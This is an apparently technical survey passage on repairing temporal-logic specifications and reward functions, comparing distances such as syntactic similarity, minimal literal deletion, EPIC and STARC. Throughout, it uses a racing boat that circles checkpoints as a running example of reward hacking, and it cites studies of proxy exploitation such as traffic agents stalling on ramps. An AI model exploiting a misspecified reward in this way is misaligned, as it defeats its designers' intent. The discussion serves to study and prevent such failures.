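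For comparison, Brizzio and colleagues randomly mutated each draft 1,000 times and kept the realisable results. AuRUS found 23 times as many repairs on average. Random mutation found more in only three cases: two of the competition's arbiters and one student specification, PCarV2-888. AuRUS averaged 4, 13 and 3 repairs on these, and they attribute these counts to the number of changes needed before a controller exists. The two arbiters were also unusual because somebody had deliberately made them unrealisable by adding requirements that contradicted the existing ones.

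To set the weights, the researchers tried many combinations on 6 of the 26 specifications. The search produced more repairs and higher similarity scores when semantic similarity had at least as much weight as syntactic similarity. This result helps in choosing weights for the search, but it can't show that semantic similarity is the better guide to what a designer meant, because those measures of success didn't include any designer's judgment.

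Another experiment switched off parts of the score. Without the status term, AuRUS did about as badly as random mutation, or worse. With all three terms, it found more repairs than with any subset, and its ten best repairs were almost always closer to the draft both syntactically and semantically. For two humanoid robot specifications, however, dropping the syntactic term gave repairs with higher semantic similarity, so a search may have to give up some of one kind of closeness to gain more of the other.

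AuRUS was designed to make specifications realisable, and nobody tested whether its closest repairs matched what a person intended. The nearest evidence is that, for four specifications, it produced repairs equivalent to some published manual ones. This shows that the search can find repairs people have chosen, but not that it ranks them first.

Two methods can both produce valid repairs near the same draft but rarely produce equivalent ones. GLASS, a tool that repairs a specification only by adding assumptions, returns a single repair for each specification. AuRUS found an equivalent of that repair for only one of 11 specifications, which suggests that a specification can have many acceptable repairs.

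### Deleting as few requirements as possible

Kim and colleagues measure closeness on an automaton instead of a formula. Each transition of their specification automaton has a condition made of literals, which are facts or their negations. If the condition is ¬red ∧ green, for instance, the automaton can take the transition only at a step where the robot is in green and not in red. The *minimal revision problem* is to find the closest automaton that the robot can satisfy in its environment.

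A revision may only delete literals from transition conditions. It may not change the states, add or remove transitions, or introduce new facts. For example, changing ¬red ∧ green to (¬red ∧ green) ∨ blue would also relax the condition, but it isn't allowed because it introduces blue, which the designer never mentioned there. The distance is the number of literals deleted, counted separately for each transition, so deleting ¬red from one transition leaves it in force elsewhere. Kim and colleagues restricted revisions this way partly to stay near the designer's intention and partly to make the search manageable.

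Deleting literals only makes conditions easier to meet. Every trace that satisfies the draft therefore satisfies the revision as well.

In one example, a planner has to move two objects. Object 2 must be in location 3 at some point after object 1 has been there, but object 1 must stay out of location 3 until object 2 arrives. Both requirements can be met only if the objects arrive together, which is impossible because only one can move at a time. The algorithm that Kim and colleagues propose deletes the literal that requires object 1 to be in location 3. Object 2 then moves there while object 1 stays where it is. This revision is at a distance of 1 from the draft, the smallest possible, but it drops half of the task. A plain count gives a literal that states the purpose of the task the same weight as any other. Kim and colleagues mention later work that weights facts by the user's preferences.

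To find the smallest revision, the method combines the automaton with a map of the environment into one graph. Each node pairs a place on the map with a state of the automaton. Some edges are blocked, and each blocked edge is labeled with the literals whose deletion would open it. The method must open a path from the start to an accepting node, and a loop that returns to that node, because the automaton reads infinite traces.

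Deleting one literal opens every edge that was blocked by that literal alone, and the deletion counts only once. The weight of a path is therefore the number of different literals on it. If each blocked edge had its own separate weight, Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm would solve the problem quickly. Here, a detour that needs more deletions at first may need fewer later, because the same deletions can open later edges.

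That sharing makes the problem NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the input. The proof translates 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, into a graph. The task in 3-SAT is to set n variables to true or false so that every clause in a list is satisfied, where a clause is three literals joined by "or". For each variable, the graph has a fork where the path must open either a "true" edge or a "false" edge, which adds 1 to its total weight. Opening that edge also opens, at no extra weight, an edge in every clause that the choice satisfies. A path through all the variables and then all the clauses can have a total weight of n exactly when some setting satisfies every clause. A fast method for finding the path with the lowest total weight would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly too.

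The proposed algorithm follows Dijkstra's closely. For each node, it stores only the smallest set of deletions found so far. It always returns a valid revision if one exists, but not always the smallest. For example, two paths may lead to the same node, one by deleting literals 1 and 2 and the other by deleting literals 1 and 3. The sets are equally large, so the algorithm keeps whichever it found first. If the rest of the path requires deleting 3 and 4, keeping {1, 2} results in four deletions instead of the three needed with {1, 3}.

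There is no limit on how many unnecessary deletions the algorithm can make. Kim and colleagues construct a graph in which the same two extra deletions would get a path through every junction. At each junction, however, the algorithm chooses a single new deletion because that adds fewer deletions than the shared pair. It ends up with m + 1 deletions, where m can be any size, while the best revision needs three. Their proof that the algorithm makes at most twice as many deletions as necessary covers only a special class of graphs without loops.

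On random graphs, the algorithm did much better than this. Kim and colleagues ran 200 tests at each of six sizes, from 9 to 529 nodes, and compared the results with an exhaustive search. The algorithm never deleted more than 1.33 times as many literals as necessary, and it usually matched the optimum. At 529 nodes, it took 1.9 seconds on average, against about 36 minutes for the exhaustive search. However, the exhaustive search finished only 137 of the 200 tests of that size within eight hours, and none of those needed more than five deletions. The algorithm returned as many as 30 deletions on other tests, whose optimum is unknown, so the comparison covers the easier cases.

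Minimal revision could also use human corrections, although Kim and colleagues don't apply it that way. If the draft rejects a trace that a designer labels good, that trace can take the place of the environment, and the smallest revision is the fewest deletions that make the draft accept it. The method can't use a trace labelled bad, because no deletion can make the automaton reject a trace it used to accept.

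### Repairs that only tighten the draft

AutoSpec, built by Ambadkar and colleagues, works in the opposite direction, because it guarantees that anything that satisfies its refinement also satisfies the draft.

It works on specifications made of reach-avoid tasks, in which the agent has to get from one region to another while staying inside a safe set. A graph represents the whole task, with regions as nodes and reach-avoid tasks as edges. When the agent's success rate on an edge is below a threshold, AutoSpec samples runs from the trained agent and tries four refinements, starting with the most local:

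1. SeqRefine shrinks the target region to the part around the states that successful runs reached. It also removes from the safe set an area around the last few states of runs that ended in failure.
2. AddRefine places a waypoint around the midpoints of successful runs, which splits one long task into two shorter ones.
3. PastRefine separates the starting states that led to success from those that led to failure, and keeps the successful side.
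4. OrRefine adds a detour through another region that already has an edge to the target.

The guarantee holds for SeqRefine and PastRefine because a smaller region lies inside the original one. A run through an added waypoint still goes from the original start to the original target without leaving the safe set. The guarantee also holds for OrRefine, even though it adds edges, because both legs of the detour must stay inside the original edge's safe set, so a run that takes the detour has also completed the original task.

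The guarantee has a cost, which takes one line of logic to derive. Write φᵣ for the refined specification and τ for a run:

$$(\tau\models\varphi_r\Rightarrow\tau\models\varphi_0)\quad\text{is equivalent to}\quad(\tau\not\models\varphi_0\Rightarrow\tau\not\models\varphi_r)$$

A refinement rejects every run that the draft rejects, and so does any further refinement, because implication is transitive. If the arm's designer wrote G ¬blue by mistake, no refinement will let the arm visit blue.

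The guarantee also doesn't limit how far a refinement can move from the draft. A specification that accepts no runs refines every draft, because no run can satisfy it while violating the draft. In practice, AutoSpec stays near the draft because it tries local changes first and stops when one works. Ambadkar and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not be the best refinement available.

They tested the refinements separately on small maps of nine rooms, using a learning algorithm called DiRL.

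| Refinement | Obstacle | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqRefine | Part of the goal region is a trap | 15% | 85% |
| SeqRefine | The shortest route uses a dangerous narrow passage | 30% | 75% |
| AddRefine | The route crosses many rooms | 20% | 90% |
| PastRefine | Some starting states can't reach the goal | 40% | 80% |

On another map, the direct route was blocked and never succeeded, but OrRefine found a way around. On a map of 100 rooms with a branching task, the full system raised success from almost zero to about 60%. On maps with random walls and regions, DiRL alone stayed near 20%. Ambadkar and colleagues report AutoSpec's success on those maps as about 60% in one part of the paper and about 50% in another. Training took about 390 seconds instead of 240.

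The published algorithm accepts a refinement only if it raises the success rate above the threshold, which these experiments set at 99%. No refinement in the table meets that rule as written, so the experiments presumably used a looser one.

AutoSpec also depends on the algorithm that trains the agent. When the researchers replaced DiRL with LSTS, which spreads training across all edges at once, the agent never succeeded on several edges of the 100-room task, so AutoSpec had no successful runs from which to compute a refinement.

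SeqRefine can over-edit because its evidence comes only from where the agent happened to go. If a goal region has a corner that the agent could reach but never explored, SeqRefine may cut that corner off. Everything the new specification accepts still satisfies the draft, so the guarantee holds, but the agent can no longer finish in a place the designer would have been happy with. Nobody would notice the mistake until a person labeled such a run good.

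### Matching the distance to the suspected error

A repair has to tighten the formula if the draft accepts a trace labelled bad, and loosen it if the draft rejects a trace labelled good. If the designer supplies both kinds of correction, the repair has to tighten the formula in some respects and loosen it in others.

Suppose the designer made an ordinary mistake and swapped two names, writing ¬blue U green where she meant ¬green U blue. The draft then accepts runs that reach green first, which she considers bad, and rejects runs that reach blue first, which she considers good. If the arm can't be in both regions at once, no trace satisfies both formulas, so the correct repair has a semantic similarity of 0 to the draft, even though its syntactic similarity is 0.5. A distance based on shared traces would rank this repair last.

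The table sets out which measure to try first.

| Suspected error | Measure to try first | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A forgotten requirement or prohibition | Only tighten the draft, and rank candidates by shared subformulas | Anything the draft wrongly forbids stays forbidden |
| A requirement that is too strict | Fewest deleted literals, weighted by importance | The cheapest deletion may remove the purpose of the task |
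| A missing "always", a wrong operator or swapped names | Symbol edits, weighted by how often people make each mistake | A one-symbol edit can reverse the meaning |
| A region drawn too large | Shrink the region and leave the formula alone | The new boundary may follow the agent's habits instead of the designer's wishes |
| An error outside the situations the designer tested and approved | Shared traces, counted only over runs like the ones she saw | A count over all traces is mostly about runs that no agent would produce |

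The last row differs from AuRUS, which weights every trace equally in its count. The runs that a designer watched and approved may be a tiny fraction of the traces that satisfy her formula. Kim and colleagues combine the formula with a map of the environment, which at least excludes physically impossible runs.

Often nobody knows which kind of error to suspect. It is then worth ranking the candidates twice, once by textual distance from the draft and once by behavioural distance, and comparing the top candidate from each ranking. If the two aren't equivalent, some trace satisfies one but not the other, and the designer can label that trace.

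## Choosing a distance between reward functions

Reward functions, like formulas, can be compared by how they are written or by how they behave. A reward function is written as a list of numbers, so measuring how far a repair has moved from the draft can be as simple as subtracting one list from the other. Its behaviour is the order in which it ranks policies. A repair can change every number without affecting that order, but even a slight change to one number can reverse it.

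### The smallest change to the boat's weights

The boat's draft reward gives 10 points for finishing and 1 for each checkpoint. Suppose the race is shorter than before, so that a boat circling in the lagoon passes 20 checkpoints before time runs out. Circling scores 20, while finishing scores 15, with 10 for the finish and 5 for the checkpoints along the way. The designer watches both runs and prefers the one that finishes, so the repaired reward must score that run at least 1 point higher than the circling run.

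Write F for the finish weight and C for the checkpoint weight. The two runs differ by one finish and 15 checkpoints, so the correction requires F − 15C ≥ 1. The draft gives 10 − 15 = −5, which is 6 short. The *L2 distance* between two sets of weights is the square root of the summed squared changes. The smallest L2 edit that meets the requirement is:

$$(F,C)=(10,\,1)+\frac{6}{1^2+15^2}\,(1,\,-15)\approx(10.03,\;0.602)$$

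C changes 15 times as much as F because the runs differ by 15 checkpoints and only one finish. The table compares this edit with others. It also includes a loop that nobody has judged, in which the boat turns a little more tightly and passes 22 checkpoints.

| Edit | F | C | Finishing | 20-checkpoint loop | 22-checkpoint loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the draft) | 10 | 1 | 15 | 20 | 22 |
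| Smallest L2 distance | 10.03 | 0.602 | 13.04 | 12.04 | 13.24 |
| Smallest sum of changes (L1) | 10 | 0.6 | 13 | 12 | 13.2 |
| Smallest largest change (L∞) | 10.375 | 0.625 | 13.5 | 12.5 | 13.75 |
| Change F only | 16 | 1 | 21 | 20 | 22 |
| Pay nothing for repeated checkpoints | 10 | 1 for a first pass, 0 after | 15 | 3 | 3 |

The first four repairs all satisfy the correction, but under each of them the boat still scores higher by taking the longer loop than by finishing. When C is positive, a loop beats finishing once it passes more than 5 + F/C checkpoints. The L2 repair puts that limit at 21.7, just beyond the run the designer saw. A smallest edit changes the reward function only enough to satisfy the correction, so the agent needs to change its behavior only slightly to find the next loophole.

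Removing the reward for repeat checkpoint passes eliminates the incentive to circle instead of finishing, whatever the loop length, but it is a larger edit. It splits the checkpoint feature into first passes and repeat passes, which both have weight 1 in the draft, and changes the repeat weight to 0. This puts it at an L2 distance of 1 from the draft, compared with 0.40 for the smallest edit in the table.

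Even with the new feature, an L2 method wouldn't find this repair. With three weights to adjust, the smallest L2 edit sets the reward at 10.02 for finishing, 1.04 for a first pass and 0.65 for a repeat. The 22-checkpoint loop then earns 15.53 in total, more than the 15.22 for finishing.

Counting changed terms works slightly better. Repeat weights of 0.647 and 0 both satisfy the correction, and each changes one term, so they tie. Breaking the tie requires another criterion, such as the designer's likely intent: a designer who forgot about repeats probably wants them to earn no reward rather than 0.647.

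L2 distance also depends on units, so changing them can change the repair even when the race is the same. If the designer had counted checkpoints in tens, with a draft weight of 10 per ten, the smallest edit would give F = 11.85 and a checkpoint weight of 7.23 per ten, or 0.72 each. Anyone who uses L2 should therefore scale the features first, ideally so that a one-unit error is equally likely in each weight.

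### Large changes that leave behaviour alone

Suppose the designer adds three terms to the boat's reward: 100 for entering the lagoon, −100 for leaving it, and −100 if the race ends while the boat is inside. The new reward function is at an L2 distance of 173 from the draft, but every run has the same return as before, because each visit to the lagoon adds 100 and then subtracts it.

This is potential-based shaping. Its potential Φ is 100 inside the lagoon and 0 everywhere else, including after the race. Over a run of T steps, the added rewards cancel in pairs:

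$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The agent can't change Φ(s₀), because it doesn't choose where it starts. In a run that never ends, with γ below 1 and a bounded potential, the other term shrinks to zero. In a race that ends, Φ must have the same value in every possible final state, which is why the boat needs the third charge. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) also restates an older theorem, which is the converse. If an added reward isn't potential shaping, then for some original reward and some environment, it will make a completely different set of policies optimal.

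A small change to the reward can also change which policy is better. With F at 10, raising C from 0.66 to 0.67 increases the return from finishing from 13.30 to 13.35, but increases the return from the 20-checkpoint loop from 13.20 to 13.40, so the loop overtakes finishing. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) give the extreme case in *STARC*, where a reward is multiplied by a tiny positive number and compared with its own negative. The two can be arbitrarily close in L2 distance, but they rank all policies in opposite orders.

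A gridworld exercise in *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) has a threshold of this kind. Rewarding the agent for falling into a pit changes the best policy only if the reward exceeds 7.774. At +20, the best policy is to walk into the nearest pit, and the learning algorithm found that policy in all ten runs. At +5, the best policy is still to avoid the pit, but an undertrained agent went there. Changing the reward to correct that agent would alter a specification that already ranked the right behaviour first.

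### EPIC and STARC

Gleave and colleagues built a distance that treats shaped and rescaled versions of a reward as the same reward. They call it Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It first converts each reward R to a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here S and S′ are states and A is an action, all drawn at random from fixed distributions. If shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the reward of every transition that leaves s, the average reward for leaving s also falls by Φ(s), so subtracting that average cancels the change. The other terms cancel the next state's shaping and any constant shift.

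EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over transitions drawn from a chosen *coverage distribution*. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

On a 3 × 3 grid, a sparse reward and a dense reward that look quite different have an EPIC distance of 0. Two others, called Path and Cliff, have a distance of 0.27, although the same route is best under both when the agent always moves where it intends. If the floor is slippery, the best policy for Cliff takes a detour that lowers the reward by 1 to avoid the risk of a fall that lowers it by 4. The EPIC distance reflects this difference because it doesn't depend on how the environment moves the agent.

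The drawback of that independence is that the random S′ can produce transitions no agent could make, such as teleporting across the map. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC therefore evaluates learned rewards outside their training data, where their values are inaccurate. A repair with a learned correction term, like the one Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues train, would have the same problem.

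STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, uses the environment's transitions instead. It also ignores a second kind of harmless change, in which reward moves between the possible next states of an action without altering the action's expected reward. One of its standard forms is:

$$c(R)(s,a,s')=\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S')-V^{\pi}(s)+\gamma V^{\pi}(S')\big]$$

V^π(s) is the expected return from state s under any fixed policy π, such as acting at random, and S′ is now a next state that the environment could produce. STARC divides each standard form by its size and measures the distance between the results. This distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

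The main theorem bounds how much damage an imperfect reward can do. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under rewards R₁ and R₂. If R₂ rates π₂ at least as high as π₁, then for some constant U:

$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\;\le\;U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\,d(R_1,R_2)$$

If R₁ is the intention and R₂ the repair, the left side is what the designer loses when training moves the agent from π₁ to π₂. Skalse and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so a large distance guarantees that some such move would lose the designer a lot. EPIC has neither bound in this form. Its upper bound scales with the size of the reward values in R₁, which can be huge even when the best and worst policies earn nearly the same.

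In small random environments with 32 states, Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.856 for a STARC distance that also used L2, and 0.873 for one that used L1. They also estimated STARC from samples for a simulated robot arm. The estimated distance between the reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90 on a scale that runs to 2, although the true distance is 0. The estimates still ranked four alternative rewards in the expected order, but a penalty based on them would count harmless shaping against a repair.

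### A good measure of error can be a poor prior

These distances can compare any two reward functions, but a repair method can only use them to compare its candidates with the draft. The designer needs a repair close to the intended reward, which is not the same as a repair close to the draft when the draft leads to bad behavior.

The boat example shows how much these distances can differ. We treat the finishing run and the two loops as the only options, and suppose the designer values the finish and considers both loops equally worthless. For a one-off choice like this, a STARC-style distance takes each reward function's three returns, subtracts their average and scales the resulting vector to length 1. The distance is half the L2 distance between the two scaled vectors.

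| Reward | Distance from the draft | Distance from the intention |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | 0 | 0.99 |
| Smallest L2 edit | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Pay nothing for repeated checkpoints | 0.99 | 0 |

The draft ranks these runs in almost the opposite order to the designer, so the right repair is almost as far from the draft as a reward can be. By the triangle inequality, any repair within 0.2 of this draft is at least 0.79 from the intended reward. Using such a distance as a minimal-change prior means assuming that the draft already ranks most behaviour correctly, but people usually start a repair because they have evidence that it doesn't.

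*Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) uses EPIC as a penalty while learning rewards for several objectives. For repair, it is safer to use EPIC to compare the candidates with one another. Two candidates at distance zero are the same repair written with different numbers, so there is no point in asking the designer to choose between them.

The comparison still depends on which transitions it covers. To test this, Gleave and colleagues designed a maze reward called Mirage. It matches the true reward except near one distant state, where it is higher than at the real goal.

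| Reward | EPIC distance × 1,000, random runs | EPIC distance × 1,000, random and expert runs mixed | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.06 | 0.04 | −5.19 |
| Learned from reward labels | 35.8 | 26.1 | −5.47 |
| Learned from preferences | 68.7 | 56.8 | −5.57 |
| Mirage | 17.0 | 397 | −30.4 |

Mirage looks better than both learned rewards when measured on random runs, because those runs rarely get past the wall to the false goal. But agents trained on Mirage do far worse than agents trained on either learned reward. The boat's lagoon is a similar trap, so the coverage distribution for a repair should include runs by the agent that exposed the fault as well as ordinary runs.

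### Closeness in behaviour

Another approach compares what agents do instead of their rewards. A policy's *occupancy measure* is the share of its time, discounted by γ, that it spends on each state-action pair. Expected return is the sum of the rewards weighted by these shares, up to a constant factor, so two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same expected return under every reward function that depends only on states and actions.

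Staying close to the draft's own behaviour would make the boat keep circling. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead measures distance from a reference policy, a known way of acting that is acceptable but may be weak. In one of its traffic simulations, the agent's reward agreed reasonably well with the true reward on ordinary driving. But maximising the agent's reward made cars stop indefinitely on a motorway on-ramp, which human drivers hardly ever do, and the two rewards no longer agreed.

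The proposed remedy penalises the χ² divergence between the two occupancy measures. This divergence sums, over all state-action pairs, the squared difference between the new share and the reference share, divided by the reference share. Raising a pair's share from 20% to 50% adds 0.45, whereas raising it from 0.1% to 50% adds 249. The penalty therefore falls mostly on behaviour that the reference policy almost never shows.

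*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the penalty's weight as σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the agent's reward and r is its correlation with the true reward, both under the reference policy. If σ is 10, a correlation of 0.6 gives a weight of 8, and 0.95 gives 3.1. Nobody observes the true reward, so r has to be estimated.

If the boat's reference policy races, this distance would heavily penalise circling at any loop length, without changing the reward. It would also penalise an excellent shortcut that the reference policy never takes. It limits the policy but doesn't repair the specification, so the next agent trained on the draft without the penalty will circle again.

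### Changing a reward as little as possible

The boat's correction covers one loop. Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, study a designer who can say much more. She has a reward r₀ and a list of admissible actions for each state, and wants the smallest change to r₀ after which the agent will take only admissible actions. Their problem is:

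$$\min_{r}\;\max_{\pi\in\mathrm{OPT}_\varepsilon(r)}\;\|r-r_0\|_2-\alpha\,\rho(\pi,r_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathrm{OPT}_\varepsilon(r)\subseteq\Pi_{\text{adm}}$$

OPT_ε(r) contains every deterministic policy whose score under the new reward is within ε of the best. The score ρ is the expected return multiplied by 1 − γ. Π_adm is the set of policies that take only admissible actions in the states they reach. The constraint covers every near-best policy, so the designer doesn't have to rely on the agent choosing an admissible one. For the same reason, the maximum corresponds to the agent picking the near-best policy that she likes least. α is the weight she gives to the agent's score under r₀.

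If actions don't affect which state comes next, each state can be solved exactly on its own. Suppose three actions have rewards of 10, 8 and 4, only the third is admissible, and its reward must exceed the others by at least 1. The smallest L2 edit lowers the first two rewards to 7 and raises the third to 8, at a distance of about 5.1. Raising only the third reward, to 11, would give a distance of 7.

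L2 favours many moderate changes over one large one. Here the L2 repair also makes the first and second actions equal, although the draft ranked the first higher.

When actions do affect later states, the problem is NP-hard, even with α = 0, and it is also hard to approximate. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a cost within a constant factor of the smallest, or even within a certain factor that grows with the number of states and actions. Making one chosen policy optimal is much easier. The difficulty is in choosing the policy, because the admissible set can contain exponentially many and each requires a different edit.

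Banihashem and colleagues therefore analyse a version in which the designer also selects an admissible policy to make optimal. Let Δ be the gap, scored under r₀, between the best policy overall and the best admissible one. Let T be the distance of the best edit plus α times the score it gives up. Then:

$$\Big(\alpha+\frac{1-\gamma}{2}\Big)\Delta\;\le\;T\;\le\;\Big(\alpha+\frac{1}{\mu_{\min}}\Big)\Delta+\text{a term proportional to }\varepsilon$$

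Here μ_min is the smallest nonzero share of time that any deterministic policy spends in any state. The more the draft favours forbidden behaviour, the larger the minimum edit. But the bounds are loose. With α = 0, γ = 0.9 and μ_min = 0.01, they run from 0.05Δ to more than 100Δ.

They propose a local search as a practical method. It starts from the best admissible policy and computes how much the reward function must change to make that policy optimal. It then forbids one of the policy's actions, finds the best remaining policy, and keeps the change if the total objective improves. It first tries the states where enforcing the policy's action appears to require the largest change in reward.

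The tests on small maps show that a small edit to the reward function can produce a poor policy. In one, an action towards a goal worth 50 is inadmissible, and two other goals are worth 10 and 5. The search steers the agent to the goal worth 5 because making that route optimal takes less change. On a map with a cliff, the search takes a safe path to the goal. A simpler method that looks only for small edits makes the agent step back and forth between the start and the square below it, which is admissible but never reaches the goal.

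A person repairing a draft from feedback is in a weaker position than this designer, because a preference between two trajectories constrains only those two runs, and naming a better action at one state constrains only that state. If the boat's designer could declare all circling inadmissible, including circling before a finish, no positive checkpoint weight would work, and the search would have to try another kind of reward. A single preference does not force that change. The term αρ(π, r₀) also needs care in repair, because it rewards the agent for scoring well on the draft, and the boat scores well on its draft by circling.

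### Small average errors and high regret

A repaired reward is often judged by its average error on recorded runs, which can be much smaller than its average error on the runs of an agent trained with it. Suppose the reward is right on every run except long loops, which it overrates by 10, and one recorded run in a thousand is a long loop. The average error on the recorded runs is 0.01. But if the overrating gives long loops the highest reward, a trained agent will choose them every time, and the average error on that agent's runs will be 10.

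Guarantees about regret therefore tend to use the largest error. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that two rewards' ratings of any policy differ by at most a constant times the largest difference between the rewards on any transition. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) bounds the regret of generating N answers and returning the one with the highest reward, and this bound also grows with the reward's largest error.

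This standard may be stricter than necessary, because some transitions could never matter. For one-step choices, *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) bounds regret using the largest error over only the actions that could plausibly be best. It also allows any shift that depends on the situation but not the action, which is the one-step counterpart of shaping.

Large errors in a reward tend to be hard to notice when they involve a feature that usually accompanies the real goal. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits a learned reward into a true part and a spurious part. If the two are related differently in the preference data than in use, optimising the reward can shift the system towards outputs that score highly only on the spurious part. In the paper's two-output example, optimising a reward that looks predictive in training lowers the true rate of acceptable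 outputs. Checkpoints are spurious in the same way, because in ordinary races the boats that pass more of them are the ones that finish.

In the theory of *Chasing the Tail* (2025), reward errors do increasingly severe damage among high-reward outputs compared with low-reward ones, and a reward can guide training even if it ranks only the good outputs accurately. A designer with time for a few more corrections should therefore make them on the runs that the repaired reward rates highest.

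### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

The regret bounds assume that training could end at any policy that scores highly under the reward function. In practice, training starts from a particular policy and changes it in small steps. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyzes which reward errors affect the path training takes under policy gradient, the standard method for training language models by reinforcement learning. Policy gradient adjusts a policy's parameters in the direction that raises expected reward.

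Their model has one prompt and a finite set of outputs. Each output y has a score, and the policy turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. If the outputs share no features, the score of y changes at the rate:

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-V\big)$$

Here π(y) is the current probability of y, r(y) its reward, and V the average reward under the current policy. An output gains quickly if it is both better than average and already common.

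The formula gives a new reason to distrust the smallest edit to the boat. Treat whole runs as outputs, and suppose an untrained boat drifts and earns nothing 94% of the time, circles 5% of the time and finishes 1% of the time. (These rates are invented.)

| Reward | Circling earns | Finishing earns | Rate for circling | Rate for finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest L2 edit | 12.04 | 13.04 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
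| Pay nothing for repeated checkpoints | 3 | 15 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

Both rewards rank finishing above the 20-checkpoint loop, but under the first, the score for circling initially grows almost five times as fast, and training may get stuck on circling. Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start, because gradients almost vanish once a policy settles on one output.

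They sort errors by their effect on the increase in true reward:

| Error | Usual effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A bad output gets the highest reward | Harmful | Training can end at the bad output |
| A common bad output gets a middling reward | Harmful | Training can stall there |
| The wrong reward is below the starting average | Benign, unless the output is the best one | The output doesn't gain probability anyway |
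| A very rare output gets the wrong reward | Benign | It barely affects the updates |
| A common, mediocre output gets too low a reward | Beneficial | Training goes past it to the best output |

In a simulation of the last case, the best output earned 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and the rest −1. Trained on these true rewards, the policy first settled on the mediocre output and stagnated. When the researchers lowered the 0.8 to −1, an error of 1.8, the policy moved directly to the best output.

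They also trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to follow two instructions at once. If the model already followed one instruction much more often than the other, a reward of 0.5 for each sometimes taught it only the easier one, while rewarding it only for following both could teach it both. When it was about equally likely to follow either at the start, both schemes tended to work. In some cases partial rewards succeeded and all-or-nothing rewards failed, so the starting probabilities don't fully determine which scheme works.

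A further experiment used four language models and 13 learned rewards. The usual test of a learned reward is how often it ranks a preferred answer above a rejected one. Shang and colleagues adjusted this test so that a wrong ranking did not count as a mistake when every rejected answer scored below the model's average. The adjusted test usually predicted the results of training better than the usual one, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The main comparison used another learned reward in place of human judgment, so even this result is indirect.

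The theory gives a reason not to use a distance that weights every error equally for repair. L2 distance, for example, would count the helpful error of 1.8 as worse than a harmful error of 0.5. EPIC and STARC have the same problem, since an error can be harmless in training even if it changes the order of policies, and can slow training even if it doesn't. A better measure would give more weight to errors on behaviour that is common under the starting policy and scores above average under the repaired reward.

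Such a measure would apply only to one agent and one training run. The proof that rare outputs are harmless requires them to be exponentially rarer as training gets longer, so an agent trained for longer may exploit an error that another agent never reaches. A designer who will reuse the repaired reward with other agents has more reason to worry about its largest error, wherever it occurs.

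## Repairing a formula from labelled traces

A distance can rank repairs but not find them. ATLAS, the tool that Zhang and colleagues used to add a blue region to the robot arm's task, uses a standard solver to find repairs. It measures closeness by shared text, much like the syntactic similarity in "Choosing a distance between formulas", so a repair can keep every symbol of the draft and still no longer enforce what the draft required.

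### How ATLAS sets up the search

ATLAS treats a formula as a graph whose nodes are operators and facts, with an edge from each operator to each formula it applies to. The arm's draft, φ₀ = F green ∧ G ¬red, has six nodes and five edges: ∧ to F, F to green, ∧ to G, G to ¬, and ¬ to red.

The user sets a maximum number of nodes. For each pair of nodes, one yes-or-no variable records whether the second is the left child of the first, and another does the same for the right child. Hard rules ensure that the solver's choices produce a valid formula. For example, ∧ and U must have two children, G and F must have one, and no node can be its own descendant.

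The traces become constraints too. Each trace must end in a loop, so a finite number of time points describes it completely. The trace (green, –), for instance, has two time points, and the second is its own successor. A further variable for each combination of trace, node and time point is true when the formula at that node holds from that time on. More hard rules tie these variables together:

- X p has the value that p has at the next time point.
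- F p is true if p is true now or at any time point ahead, including those reached by going round the loop.
- p U q is true if q is true now, or if p is true now and p U q is true at the next time point. Some time point from now on must also make q true.

Without the last requirement, the solver could set p U q to true everywhere on a loop where p always holds and q never does, because each value would be justified by the next one. Finally, the top node must be true at the start of every good trace and false at the start of every bad one.

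All of these rules are binding. Preferences enter as soft clauses, which a MaxSAT solver may violate but satisfies as far as possible. A repair has two objectives, in strict order: keep as many of the draft's edges as possible, then use as few edges as possible in total. Zhang and colleagues prove that any formula the solver returns fits the traces, and that the solver finds such a formula whenever one exists within the node limit.

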